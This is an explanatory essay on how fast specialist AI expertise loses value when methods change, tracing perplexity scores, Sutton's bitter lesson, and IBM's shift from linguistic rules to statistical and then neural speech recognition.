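# How quickly hands-on AI expertise loses value when the methods change

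## What it means for AI know-how to lose value

Hands-on expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) is the knowledge people gain by building and running a particular kind of AI system. In speech recognition, translation, computer vision and board games, specialists knew how to build the best systems of their day, but a general method later took over each task. A general method learns or searches with computation and needs little built-in knowledge of the task. The best systems still use some of what those specialists knew, but not all of it.

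This history matters whenever frontier builders, the people who design and train the strongest current AI models, make claims about successor systems, meaning later AI systems that may work on different principles. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made several such claims in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) described modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and released OpenAI's scores for how well its models predict. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear once the score reaches a certain range, though OpenAI does not know which ones. He also thinks a flood of fundamental advances in this kind of training could come "as soon as 2027".

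Pachocki's know-how supports some of his claims better than others. His description of present models rests on direct experience. His expectation of new capabilities extends a pattern that OpenAI has watched for several years. His forecast for 2027 concerns ideas that nobody has had yet, and if those ideas change how people train models, some of the know-how behind the forecast will go out of date too. Other builders make claims without naming a method. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years.

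### Networks, training, features and benchmarks

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer to other units. A large network has billions of weights, too many to set by hand, so developers use a training program to set them. The program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example.

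For a language model the right answer is simply the next piece of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might follow. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The average over all *N* tokens of a text is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the score Pachocki published:

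loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token, given the tokens before it)

According to Kanchwala, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. In terms of probability (as a geometric average), GPT-3.5 gave the correct token about a 37% chance and GPT-4 about 40%, and a model in the range Pachocki describes would give it about 50%. The cybersecurity capabilities could not be inferred from these percentages, and Pachocki concedes that the link between scores and abilities was not obvious in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying more bluntly that nobody on Earth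 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

A feature is a measurement of the input that helps a system decide. To tell handwritten digits apart, for instance, a programmer might count closed loops, since an 8 has two, a 0 has one and a 1 has none. The loop count is a hand-designed feature because a person chose and programmed it. A neural network for the same task starts from the raw image and learns features during training that no one chose. Its developers may not know what those features measure.

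A benchmark is a fixed, scored test that researchers use to compare systems. As Moritz Hardt describes the method in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, let builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

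Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. For years, researchers tested new techniques on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and current methods score about 99.87% on it. Scores approached the maximum faster on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best language model scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

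### Five layers of a builder's knowledge

A change of method does not touch everything a builder knows. Take an engineer who worked in the 1970s on a speech recogniser, a program that turns recorded speech into text. What that engineer knew falls into five layers:

1. Theory of the subject matter. For speech this is phonetics, the study of speech sounds and how the throat and mouth produce them, together with grammar.
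2. Hand-built components. These are the rules and measurements that the engineer programmed with the help of the theory, such as a list of the ways in which people pronounce each word. Hand-designed features belong here.
3. The craft of making one method work. The engineer knows which settings matter, what a failing system looks like from the outside, and which shortcuts are safe.
4. Knowledge of tasks, data and evaluation. Some recordings have wrong transcripts, some accents are missing from the test, and a better score may or may not make a better product.
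5. General mathematics and engineering. Probability, statistics and programming are the obvious examples, along with the skill of keeping large computers running.

Here, "losing value" means becoming less useful for building the best systems. A theory can lose all of that usefulness and still be correct. If developers removed the pronunciation list from every leading speech recogniser, phonetics would be as true as before. Displacement is the point at which the best systems no longer use a given kind of specialist knowledge. Carry-over is the part of a builder's knowledge that is still useful after the method has changed. Both can apply to different layers of one engineer's expertise, as when their knowledge of hand-built components is displaced but nearly all of their mathematics carries over.

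General mathematics and theory about a particular subject can overlap. Many neural networks for vision use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Convolution is general mathematics, but using it this way also builds in the idea that an object in a picture stays the same object when it moves.

The craft of making one method work is the hardest layer to judge from outside because so little of it is published. Raschka's current example is working out how much computer code to include in the training text. Craft of this kind can gain or lose importance while the basic method stays the same. Developers pretrain a language model (the next-token stage described above) before later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities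 for pacing the frontier*, notes that the pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's scores suggest how much the balance between the stages can shift. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. If the acceleration is real, anyone who extended the 2022–2025 trend into 2026 would have been badly wrong, even without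 a new paradigm.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known explanation of why built-in knowledge loses out comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, and by a large margin. As a chain of steps, the argument is this:

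1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, at an exponential rate.
2. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into their systems. In the short term this always helps, and it gives the researchers personal satisfaction.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

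Search here means trying many possibilities and keeping the best, as a chess program does with sequences of moves. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more computation, data or parameters (adjustable weights) without changing the method.

Simple arithmetic shows why sensible people would keep building knowledge into their systems. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. A fixed budget then buys about 2.8 times as much after a three-year project, 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A clever piece of built-in knowledge may well be worth more than a factor of 2.8 during one project, but over a career it has to compete with a factor of 1,000. Sutton complains that most researchers worked as if the computation available to them were constant.

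The argument depends mostly on its third step. Cheap computation by itself shows only that general methods improve, not that a system with both built-in knowledge and plenty of computation must fall behind. Sutton concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other" but says they tend to in practice, for three reasons. Time researchers spend on one is time they don't spend on the other. Researchers also become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Finally, built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it less able to use extra computation. The first two reasons are about how researchers behave, and the last is technical. None of them has to hold in every case, so the evidence for the third step has to come from history.

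Sutton describes the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he says, researchers first tried to build human understanding into the machine, and a method that used more search or more learning later outperformed theirs. He chose these cases as prominent examples of the lesson and did not count cases where built-in knowledge remained competitive. Critics dispute how well the pattern fits even the examples he chose. The vision case includes a small exception, since Sutton acknowledges that modern networks still use convolution and certain invariances.

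Sutton says much less about the researchers themselves than his essay's reputation suggests. He writes that the chess researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game "were not good losers" when a search-based machine beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he calls the effort to copy human thinking into speech recognisers a colossal waste of researchers' time. But he does not claim that these people had nothing left to contribute, that they left the field, or that their judgement about later systems was worthless. Nor does he measure how quickly their knowledge lost value. He gives only loose time spans, such as "gradually over decades" for language processing.

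In Sutton's account, the knowledge that loses out is domain knowledge, meaning theory of the subject matter and the hand-built components that embody it. Knowing how to make search and learning work is a different skill, and Sutton wants researchers to put their effort there, into methods that can discover things for themselves. Pachocki's expertise is in making such methods work. The bitter lesson therefore gives no direct reason to think this expertise will lose value, but it doesn't guarantee that it will last, because one general method can also replace another.

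The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn introduced the broader terms for such changes in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools for solving them, and a revolution replaces it with a rival that must keep much of the old problem-solving power but may lose some of it. A paradigm shift in AI is a narrower change, in which a research community changes its basic method and stops asking many of its old questions.

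### Three ways to time the loss

Claims about how fast expertise loses value often disagree because people measure the time between different events. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose the start and end events.

Time to dominance starts at the first competitive result, when a system built on the new method first matches the best older systems on a benchmark the field takes seriously. It ends when nearly all leading systems use the new method. Time to removal starts at the same result and ends when developers take the old component out of the leading systems. Removal can take much longer than dominance, because engineers often attach a new method to an old system before they rebuild the whole system. Time in the field measures how long people with the old expertise keep working in the area after that first result.

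An invented case shows how much the estimated time for expertise to lose its value can depend on the measure. A new method matches the old one in 2000 and dominates by 2005. Developers delete the last hand-built component in 2012, and half of the old specialists are still publishing in 2020. The expertise lost its value in five years if the measure is when the new method dominates, in twelve if it is when the last hand-built component is deleted, and not wholly even after twenty if it is whether the old specialists still publish.

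Each way of timing the change has its own flaw. Time to dominance depends on a starting point that people can identify only after they know which of many promising results led somewhere. It also relies on benchmarks. In the same Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article, Hardt reports that the ranking of image-recognition models on one dataset largely carries over to other datasets, but their absolute scores do not. A benchmark from that period is therefore decent evidence that one method had overtaken another, but poor evidence of the size of the gap. Rankings of language models are less reliable because nobody outside the developers can be sure what data a model was trained on.

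Time to removal comes closest to displacement as defined above, but a component can stay in a system long after it has stopped helping because replacing it is expensive. Time in the field measures how long people stay, so a specialist who switches to the new method counts as having stayed, even if none of the old know-how is still useful.

The physicist Max Planck doubted that many scientists would switch to new ideas. He thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Tests of this claim have given mixed results, but Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that outsiders publish markedly more in a life-science field after one of its star scientists dies.

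## Speech recognition at IBM: statistics in place of linguistic rules, 1972 to 1990

### What speech specialists knew in 1971

Speech researchers in 1971 knew a good deal about how the mouth and throat shape sounds, and had put much of this knowledge into programs. Their programs could adjust for the difference between a child's vowels and an adult's, and find syllables and stressed words in a recording. The researchers also wrote phonological rules, which turn a word's dictionary pronunciation into the forms people use in quick speech, as when "did you" becomes "didja".

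Speech researchers also knew that sound alone is often ambiguous. When trained people tried to read sentences from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time, they did much better if they could draw on the vocabulary and grammar. Many researchers concluded that a machine would need the same help.

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran a Speech Understanding project from 1971 to 1976. According to Paxton's *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (1977), the project aimed to recognise continuous speech about a well-specified task, with extensive use of grammatical, semantic and contextual constraints. "Understanding" was the label for systems that relied on linguistic knowledge in this way.

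One part of Hearsay-I, an early system from Carnegie Mellon University, cut the speech signal into pieces about the size of a syllable or a single speech sound, and other parts proposed words that would fit the grammar and the subject. It got 45% of words and 69% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, but only 7% of words and 21% of sentences wrong on spoken chess moves, for which its builders had prepared it carefully. Knowledge of the task helped, but people had to supply it again for each new task.

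Carnegie Mellon's later system Harpy, built by the graduate student Bruce Lowerre, did much better. Lowerre combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into one large network, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. The program followed only the paths that matched the sound nearly as well as the best one so far. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of its test sentences, which met ARPA's target of an error rate below 10%.

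Two other graduate students there, Jim and Janet Baker, had built a system called Dragon, which treated recognition entirely as a problem in probability. Frederick Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 lecture on automatic speech recognition (ASR) and machine translation (MT), calls Dragon clearly the best of the ARPA recognisers. He ranks Harpy first among the rest, which he says relied on templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, since he ran the competing group at IBM and soon hired the Bakers. Dragon and Harpy were also more alike than his division suggests, because Harpy took the idea of a single network from Dragon and searched it faster. Harpy met the ARPA target with a hand-written grammar, so the results don't show that statistics had already beaten linguistic rules.

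### Information theorists in charge

According to Jelinek, IBM worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer and that its business would then disappear. Somebody suggested working on speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing. IBM formed a group in early 1972, and Jelinek, who had come from Cornell University for a summer job, took it over a few months later.

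Jelinek's field was information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over imperfect lines. Lalit Bahl, another leading member of the group, had written his doctoral thesis on it. Jelinek recalled that only four people in the group knew anything about speech. IBM's management thought the group would need linguists to get started, so it lent them three from another department: Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson.

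Each side had already taken an interest in the other's approach. As a student, Jelinek sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser insisted that he finish his doctorate first. He then chose Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett proposed that they work together on applying information theory to language, but Hockett had lost interest by the time Jelinek arrived. Damerau had published a book in 1971 that tested a statistical model of English.

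Jelinek says the three linguists later "returned to their original group". This seems incomplete for Robinson, since according to Zwicky's *Jane J. Robinson* (2015), she moved in 1973 to SRI, a Californian research institute that was working on ARPA's project. Jelinek mentions the return while describing work from 1978 onwards, but he also says it happened at about the time IBM hired the Bakers, a year before they received their doctorates, which suggests the mid-1970s. If so, the linguists left well before IBM had a recogniser for ordinary English.

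### The noisy-channel formula

Suppose a person speaks a string of words *W* and the recogniser receives a sound signal *A*. The recogniser should choose the words that are most probable given the signal:

best *W* = the *W* that maximises P(*W*|*A*)

It is hard to estimate this probability directly, because practically every recording is new. Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, rewrites it in terms of quantities that are easier to estimate:

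P(*W*|*A*) = P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*) / P(*A*)

The signal is the same whichever words the recogniser is considering, so P(*A*) is the same for every candidate and can't affect which one wins. Dropping it gives the formula on which IBM built everything else:

best *W* = the *W* that maximises P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says *W* produces the signal *A*. The second is the probability that anyone would say *W*. Jelinek's group named their estimates of these the acoustic model and the language model, and the field still uses both terms. Information theorists call this arrangement a noisy channel. They imagine that a line has distorted the speaker's words and the receiver has to work out the original message.

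The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* has a good example of why the second factor matters. "I will be back soonish" sounds a lot like "I will be bassoon dish". Suppose the signal fits the bassoon version twice as well, but English speakers are 1,000 times as likely to say the other sentence. The product is then 500 times as large for "back soonish".

A phonetician could try to supply P(*A*|*W*) and a grammarian P(*W*), but the formula requires probabilities, and a rule that marks a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical does not provide one. Robert Mercer joined IBM in 1972 with a new doctorate and no background in speech. In a talk with a colleague (Brown and Mercer 2013, in *Twenty Years of Bitext*), he recalls feeling at once that the formula was the correct way to look at the problem.

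### Hidden Markov models

To estimate the acoustic model, IBM first simplified the sound with a program that replaced each hundredth of a second of speech with one of 200 symbols, each standing for a typical kind of sound. A one-second recording became a string of 100 symbols. The group then needed the probability that a given word would produce a given string.

They used hidden Markov models, as the Bakers had in Dragon. Such a model has a few states. At each step it produces a symbol at random and then either stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. The model is called hidden because an observer sees the symbols but not the states. The chance of staying lets the model match both fast and slow speech. A state with a 0.8 probability of repeating lasts five steps on average, or a twentieth of a second, but any one stay can be shorter or longer.

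A toy case shows the calculation. Let state 1 produce the symbol *x* with probability 0.9 and *y* with probability 0.1, let state 2 produce *x* with probability 0.2 and *y* with probability 0.8, and let staying and moving on each have probability 0.5. The signal is *x*, *x*, *y*, and the model begins in state 1 and ends in state 2. There are two ways this can happen:

- States 1, 1, 2: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.162
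- States 1, 2, 2: (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.036

The model therefore gives this signal a total probability of 0.198. With thousands of words and hundreds of steps, the number of paths becomes very large, so IBM used the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path into each state. Here the best path has a probability of 0.162. Jelinek acknowledges that this search was not optimal.

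A training procedure due largely to the mathematician Leonard Baum set the probabilities, so nobody had to choose them by hand. The procedure starts from rough values, works out which states probably produced each part of a recording with a known transcript, and changes the probabilities to make the recording more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new values.

The system now learned from recordings what a "t" sounds like, which replaced a large part of what phoneticians had been programming. It did not learn which sounds make up each word, so the group kept a pronunciation lexicon that listed every word as a sequence of speech sounds (T, EI, B, L for "table"). The system then joined its models of those sounds to form a model of the word.

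Later the group used another fact from phonetics, that a sound changes with its neighbours. They built a separate model, called a triphone, for each sound with each possible pair of neighbours. About 50 sounds give 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 triphones, far too many to train, so a program grouped similar contexts together. The engineers relied on phonetics to decide what to look for and used the data to determine how much each context mattered.

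### Perplexity

Jelinek's group started with an artificial task. A small grammar generated sentences by moving from state to state and picking a word at random at each step, with results such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." People read these sentences aloud in a soundproofed room. Because the grammar set the probabilities, the language model was exactly right, and the group could concentrate on the acoustics.

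But how hard was such a task compared with ARPA's? The ARPA teams used the average number of words that could come next, which they called the branching factor. Jelinek considered this a false measure. His group replaced it with perplexity, which depends on entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word in bits:

H = −Σ P × log₂ P, and perplexity = 2^H

If ten words are equally likely at every step, the perplexity is 10. When the number of choices varies, perplexity differs from the average branching factor, which is the average number of choices per step. If a grammar allows one word at every odd step and nine equally likely words at every even step, the average number of choices is 5. The entropy alternates between 0 and about 3.17 bits, so it averages 1.585 bits and the perplexity is 3. Perplexity describes this grammar better because two steps give nine possible sequences, as many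 as a steady choice among three words would.

By Jelinek's count, IBM's artificial grammar had a perplexity of about 7 and ARPA's had 2. For a ten-word sentence, that means about 282 million equally likely possibilities for IBM and 1,024 for ARPA. However, perplexity doesn't measure how alike the competing words sound, and the soundproofed room made IBM's task easier. Jelinek also illustrates ARPA's task with questions about naval ships that seem to come from a government test set of the 1980s, so the 2 may be a rough recollection. Still, the comparison makes Harpy's 95% weaker evidence of what rules could do with ordinary speech.

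The measure has outlasted nearly everything else in the system. The loss that developers use to score today's language models is its natural logarithm.

### Trigrams in place of a little grammar

About 1978 the group switched from artificial sentences to ordinary English. Their new recogniser, Tangora, was named after a champion typist who had managed 147 words a minute in 1923. It was meant to transcribe sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, at close to the speed of speech. The group delivered it by 1984, as they had promised management. To make the job easier, they had speakers pause between words and trained the acoustic model separately for each speaker.

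The language model was now the main difficulty, because nobody knew the true probabilities of English sentences. The group assumed that the answer involved grammar. Before he left the group, Petrick had told them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke.

John Cocke, a celebrated IBM computer designer, suggested something much cruder. The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on, with each word depending on everything before it. A trigram model pretends that each word depends only on the previous two:

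P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ) ≈ P(*w*₁, *w*₂) × P(*w*₃|*w*₁, *w*₂) × … × P(*w*ₖ|*w*ₖ₋₂, *w*ₖ₋₁)

A computer can estimate the factors by counting. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "in the house" occurs 20 times, the estimate for "house" after "in the" is 0.02. Chomsky's followers had good reason to think that English doesn't work like this, since a verb may have to agree with a noun a dozen words back. The IBM group did not dispute this. In an exchange under Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that Jelinek's favourite adjective for such models was "moronic". Liberman took the word as a sincere challenge to do better, from a man who had found it hard to make provable improvements.

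The group's statistical methods needed text, and in the 1970s very little was in a form that computers could read. Mercer describes the search for natural English with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in simplified English. The group then paid typists to copy out children's books such as the Hardy Boys, but found the same problem after about a million words. Damerau, the linguist, helped the statistical programme a good deal by knowing where to find data. He told the group that the US patent office had computerised its patents on laser technology, and from these they assembled about 1.5 million words of suitable sentences.

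Even that much text leaves most trigrams unseen. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion of them, and 1.5 million words of running text can contain at most 0.15%. Many of the rest are nonsense, but plenty are ordinary phrases that didn't happen to come up. Simple counting gives such a phrase a probability of zero. Because the formula multiplies all the factors, any sentence containing the phrase also gets zero, and the recogniser would always get that sentence wrong.

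The remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability to events that the counts have missed. IBM's first version mixed three frequencies, each with its own weight:

P(word | previous two) = λ₃ × f(word | previous two) + λ₂ × f(word | previous one) + λ₁ × f(word)

The weights add up to 1. Say they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A word has never followed these two particular words, so its first frequency is 0. It follows the second of them 2% of the time, and it makes up 0.1% of all the words in the text. Then:

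0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

The recogniser now gives the word a probability of about 1 in 164 and can still select it if the sound fits. The developers have to set the weights using text they kept out of the counts, because the trigram frequencies always fit the counted text best and would otherwise get all the weight.

Choosing weights, finding text and deciding which counts to trust became a separate skill, which the IBM group taught in courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. Even people who knew ARPA's approach well found the results hard to believe. Bill Benzon, who had summarised the ARPA project's technical reports for a journal in the 1970s, commented on Liberman's post: "It shouldn't have been possible to achieve those results with those methods."

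### The line about firing linguists

Jelinek is best known for a remark that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist, but accounts differ on its wording and date. Roger Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, places it at a speech recognition workshop in 1985 and reports him saying that every time he fired a "phonetician/linguist", "the performance of our system goes up". Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, in which Jelinek himself remembers a milder version: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". He dated it to a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988. In the speech researcher Steve Young's version, a linguist resigned, Jelinek hired an engineer as the replacement, and the improvement gave him the idea of encouraging others to leave.

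Jelinek discussed the line in a 2004 lecture, published the next year as "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", and quoted it as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". He had hoped for years that the story was apocryphal, but accepted that he had said something like it in public. He added that he had never fired anyone, least of all a linguist.

The published version lists the Wayne talk under 1998, which must be a slip. In their 1990 report on the meeting, *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Palmer and Finin date it to 7–9 December 1988 and record that Jelinek spoke on the second day about how to evaluate programs that analyse grammar. Cox, in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (2010), also reports that Jelinek's lecture appears to cite the talk as 1988. The 1985 date is harder to rule out, because Jelinek may well have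 used the line twice. A comment under the blog post *very sad news* (2010) points to a 1996 paper in which he had already discussed the line's origin.

When someone brought up the story at the 2013 event, Mercer replied that Jelinek really had said it and added, "And it was true!" Peter Brown, who had worked with both of them at IBM, objected that Jelinek "kept bringing in linguists".

Even if Mercer was right that performance rose after linguists left, that would be weak evidence that they had been holding the system back. IBM's recogniser was improving for most of this period as computers got faster and text collections grew, so it would have improved after almost anyone left.

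### What IBM still wanted from linguistics

The IBM group's conduct fits badly with the popular account that it discovered knowledge of language was useless and threw it out. Jelinek says they were unhappy with their crude word-counting model and "sure" that a suitable grammatical approach would do better. They wanted to learn the grammar from data, so they needed a treebank, a collection of sentences in which people have marked the grammatical structure. In a treebank, "The dog chased the cat" has labeled brackets around "the dog", "the cat" and "chased the cat".

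Researchers at Lancaster University, led by the linguists Geoffrey Leech and Geoffrey Sampson, had already made a small treebank by hand. In 1987 IBM commissioned a much larger one from Lancaster. Jelinek wanted quantity even if quality suffered somewhat, and he believed that intelligent native speakers would mark the sentences better than linguistic experts because their errors would tend to cancel out. Local housewives did most of the work. According to Palmer and Finin, the later American treebank at the University of Pennsylvania followed many guidelines that Jelinek had suggested.

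IBM still paid for grammatical knowledge, and linguists decided what a noun phrase was and which distinctions to mark. But they no longer wrote the rules that the machine would use, which was a real loss for specialists whose main skill was writing such rules.

The group had also expected that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would help to predict the next one, but at first it didn't. They also tried decision trees, which predict the next word using a series of questions about the earlier words, instead of always using the last two as trigrams do. Mercer remembers a tree that could use the previous 20 words and took about a year of computer time to build. It clearly beat trigrams, but Jelinek says that the gains from such methods did not justify the complication, particularly once the internet made enormous amounts of text available.

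Brown had been confident that the field would adopt decision trees and a related technique called maximum entropy. When he and Mercer came back in 2013, after twenty years in finance, they learned that Google was using plain five-word sequences. "That's really the crude force of computers," Brown said. Maximum entropy did become important in other language tasks, as other speakers told him, but Brown, who had helped build the statistical approach, had misjudged how its language models would develop.

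Linguistic theory was part of the trouble. Palmer and Finin, both computational linguists, wrote that for many phenomena of meaning and context, past analysis had very little to offer developers. The theory of syntax was more developed, but it too contributed little to useful algorithms. Brown explained IBM's side by saying, "We just didn't know any linguistics."

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the joke makes. Hand-written grammars never gained a place in IBM's recogniser because nobody could get better probabilities from them than from counting. The recogniser still used knowledge of pronunciation in its lexicon and triphones. Jelinek kept trying to add grammar to language models, and in 2000 he and his former student Ciprian Chelba published one that used sentence structure.

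### Bob Moore changes his mind

Bob Moore, one of the specialists on the other side, contributed to *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010), a collection of tributes from researchers at Google. He recalls first hearing Jelinek speak in 1984, at a workshop that IBM sponsored, and understanding little except the idea of predicting a word from the few before it. He writes that he was so steeped in formal grammars that he was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful".

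About five years later, Moore began to meet Jelinek often, at conferences and at meetings organised by DARPA, as ARPA was by then called. Like many others in computational linguistics, he gradually came to appreciate the statistical approach, and it eventually dominated his own research. He became expert enough that, at the 2013 event, he explained to Brown and Mercer why translation researchers had moved away from the techniques the two men favoured.

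Moore's account is one man's memory, written as a tribute, and it doesn't show how many of his colleagues made the same move. He badly misjudged the new method in 1984, though he was an expert on language and had listened to its leading advocate. His career still survived the change, because he could learn the method once he took it seriously. Resistance lasted longer in translation, where a reviewer dismissed the IBM group's first paper in 1988.

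Fernando Pereira, another contributor to Chelba's collection, was not fully convinced by Jelinek's programme when he first heard about it. Pereira later helped to invent a new way of representing speech recognition models as networks, and Jelinek was sceptical. Jelinek became a strong supporter after a team at a summer workshop used the software successfully. Pereira thinks in hindsight that Jelinek was right to wait for results.

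By the early 2000s, the statistical methods had become the established expertise. Roger Moore surveyed the 222 people attending a leading speech recognition workshop in 2003, and a little under half responded. When asked when most recognisers would completely abandon hidden Markov models, 41% of respondents answered "never", and 47% gave that answer for models that count short word sequences. Neural networks have since replaced both in the leading systems.

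## Speech recognition again: neural networks in place of statistical craft

Jelinek ended his 2009 lecture by saying that speech recognition and machine translation were so far from solved that the field could keep accepting students without fear that they would have to search, "in the middle of their careers, for new fields of action". He was right that the problems would last, but he did not say that the methods would. Within ten years, Google was selling phones whose speech recogniser used almost none of the components of IBM's design.

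### What a speech engineer knew in 2009

Speech recognisers in 2009 still followed IBM's design, using hidden Markov models to model the sounds and counts of short word sequences to model the language. Engineers had spent three decades refining each part, and these refinements made up most of what a specialist knew.

The work began with the features, a few numbers that a program computed from the sound every hundredth of a second. These were usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the rough shape of the frequency spectrum and leave out detail that engineers considered useless for telling words apart.

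The next step was to work out how well those numbers fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. IBM had long since replaced its 200 sound symbols with Gaussian mixtures, which give the probability of the measurements *x* in state *s* as a weighted sum of bell curves:

P(*x*|*s*) = Σ *c*ₘ × N(*x*; *μ*ₘ, *σ*ₘ²)

Each curve N has its own centre *μ* and width *σ*, and the weights *c* add up to 1. With several curves, one state can cover the same vowel in a high voice and a low one. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft system with 9,304 states, 40 curves per state and 39 measurements. Each curve needs 39 centres, 39 widths and a weight, so the engineers had to estimate about 29.4 million numbers.

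The states belonged to triphones, which are models of a sound between two particular neighbours, and decision trees had sorted these triphones into groups. Speaker adaptation was another speciality, and one of its techniques stretched or squeezed the frequency scale to allow for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. Discriminative training then adjusted the trained model to score the correct transcript further above the alternatives. Finally, engineers merged the acoustic model, the pronunciation lexicon and the language model into one very large decoding graph and wrote programs to find the best path through it.

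### A network inside the old system

Researchers had tried neural networks as acoustic models around 1990, usually with a single layer of units between input and output, but the benefit was too small for them to replace Gaussian mixtures. The networks that succeeded twenty years later were "deep", with several such layers, but at first they replaced only one part of the old system.

A typical network received 11 frames of sound, about a tenth of a second, and gave a probability for every hidden Markov state. The rest of the system needed the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Engineers got it, up to a constant, by dividing by how common each state was in the training data:

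P(*x*|*s*) ∝ P(*s*|*x*) / P(*s*)

Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and a rare consonant 0.03, and that silence fills 30% of the training data and the consonant 0.1%. Dividing each probability by its share of the data gives scores of 1 for silence and 30 for the consonant. The sound therefore fits the consonant much better, although the network gave silence ten times the probability.

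The triphones, lexicon, language model and decoding graph all stayed. Even the network's training labels came from the old method, because a Gaussian system first assigned each frame of the recordings to a state. In experiments with Bing voice search, a better Gaussian system produced better labels and therefore a better network.

Speech recognition systems are usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained a hybrid of this kind on about 300 hours of telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection. It cut the word error rate on a test set of calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. A Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours of speech, with speaker adaptation and several passes over each recording, scored 18.6%.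 Replacing one component had reduced errors about as much as using six times the data and a good deal of the remaining craft.

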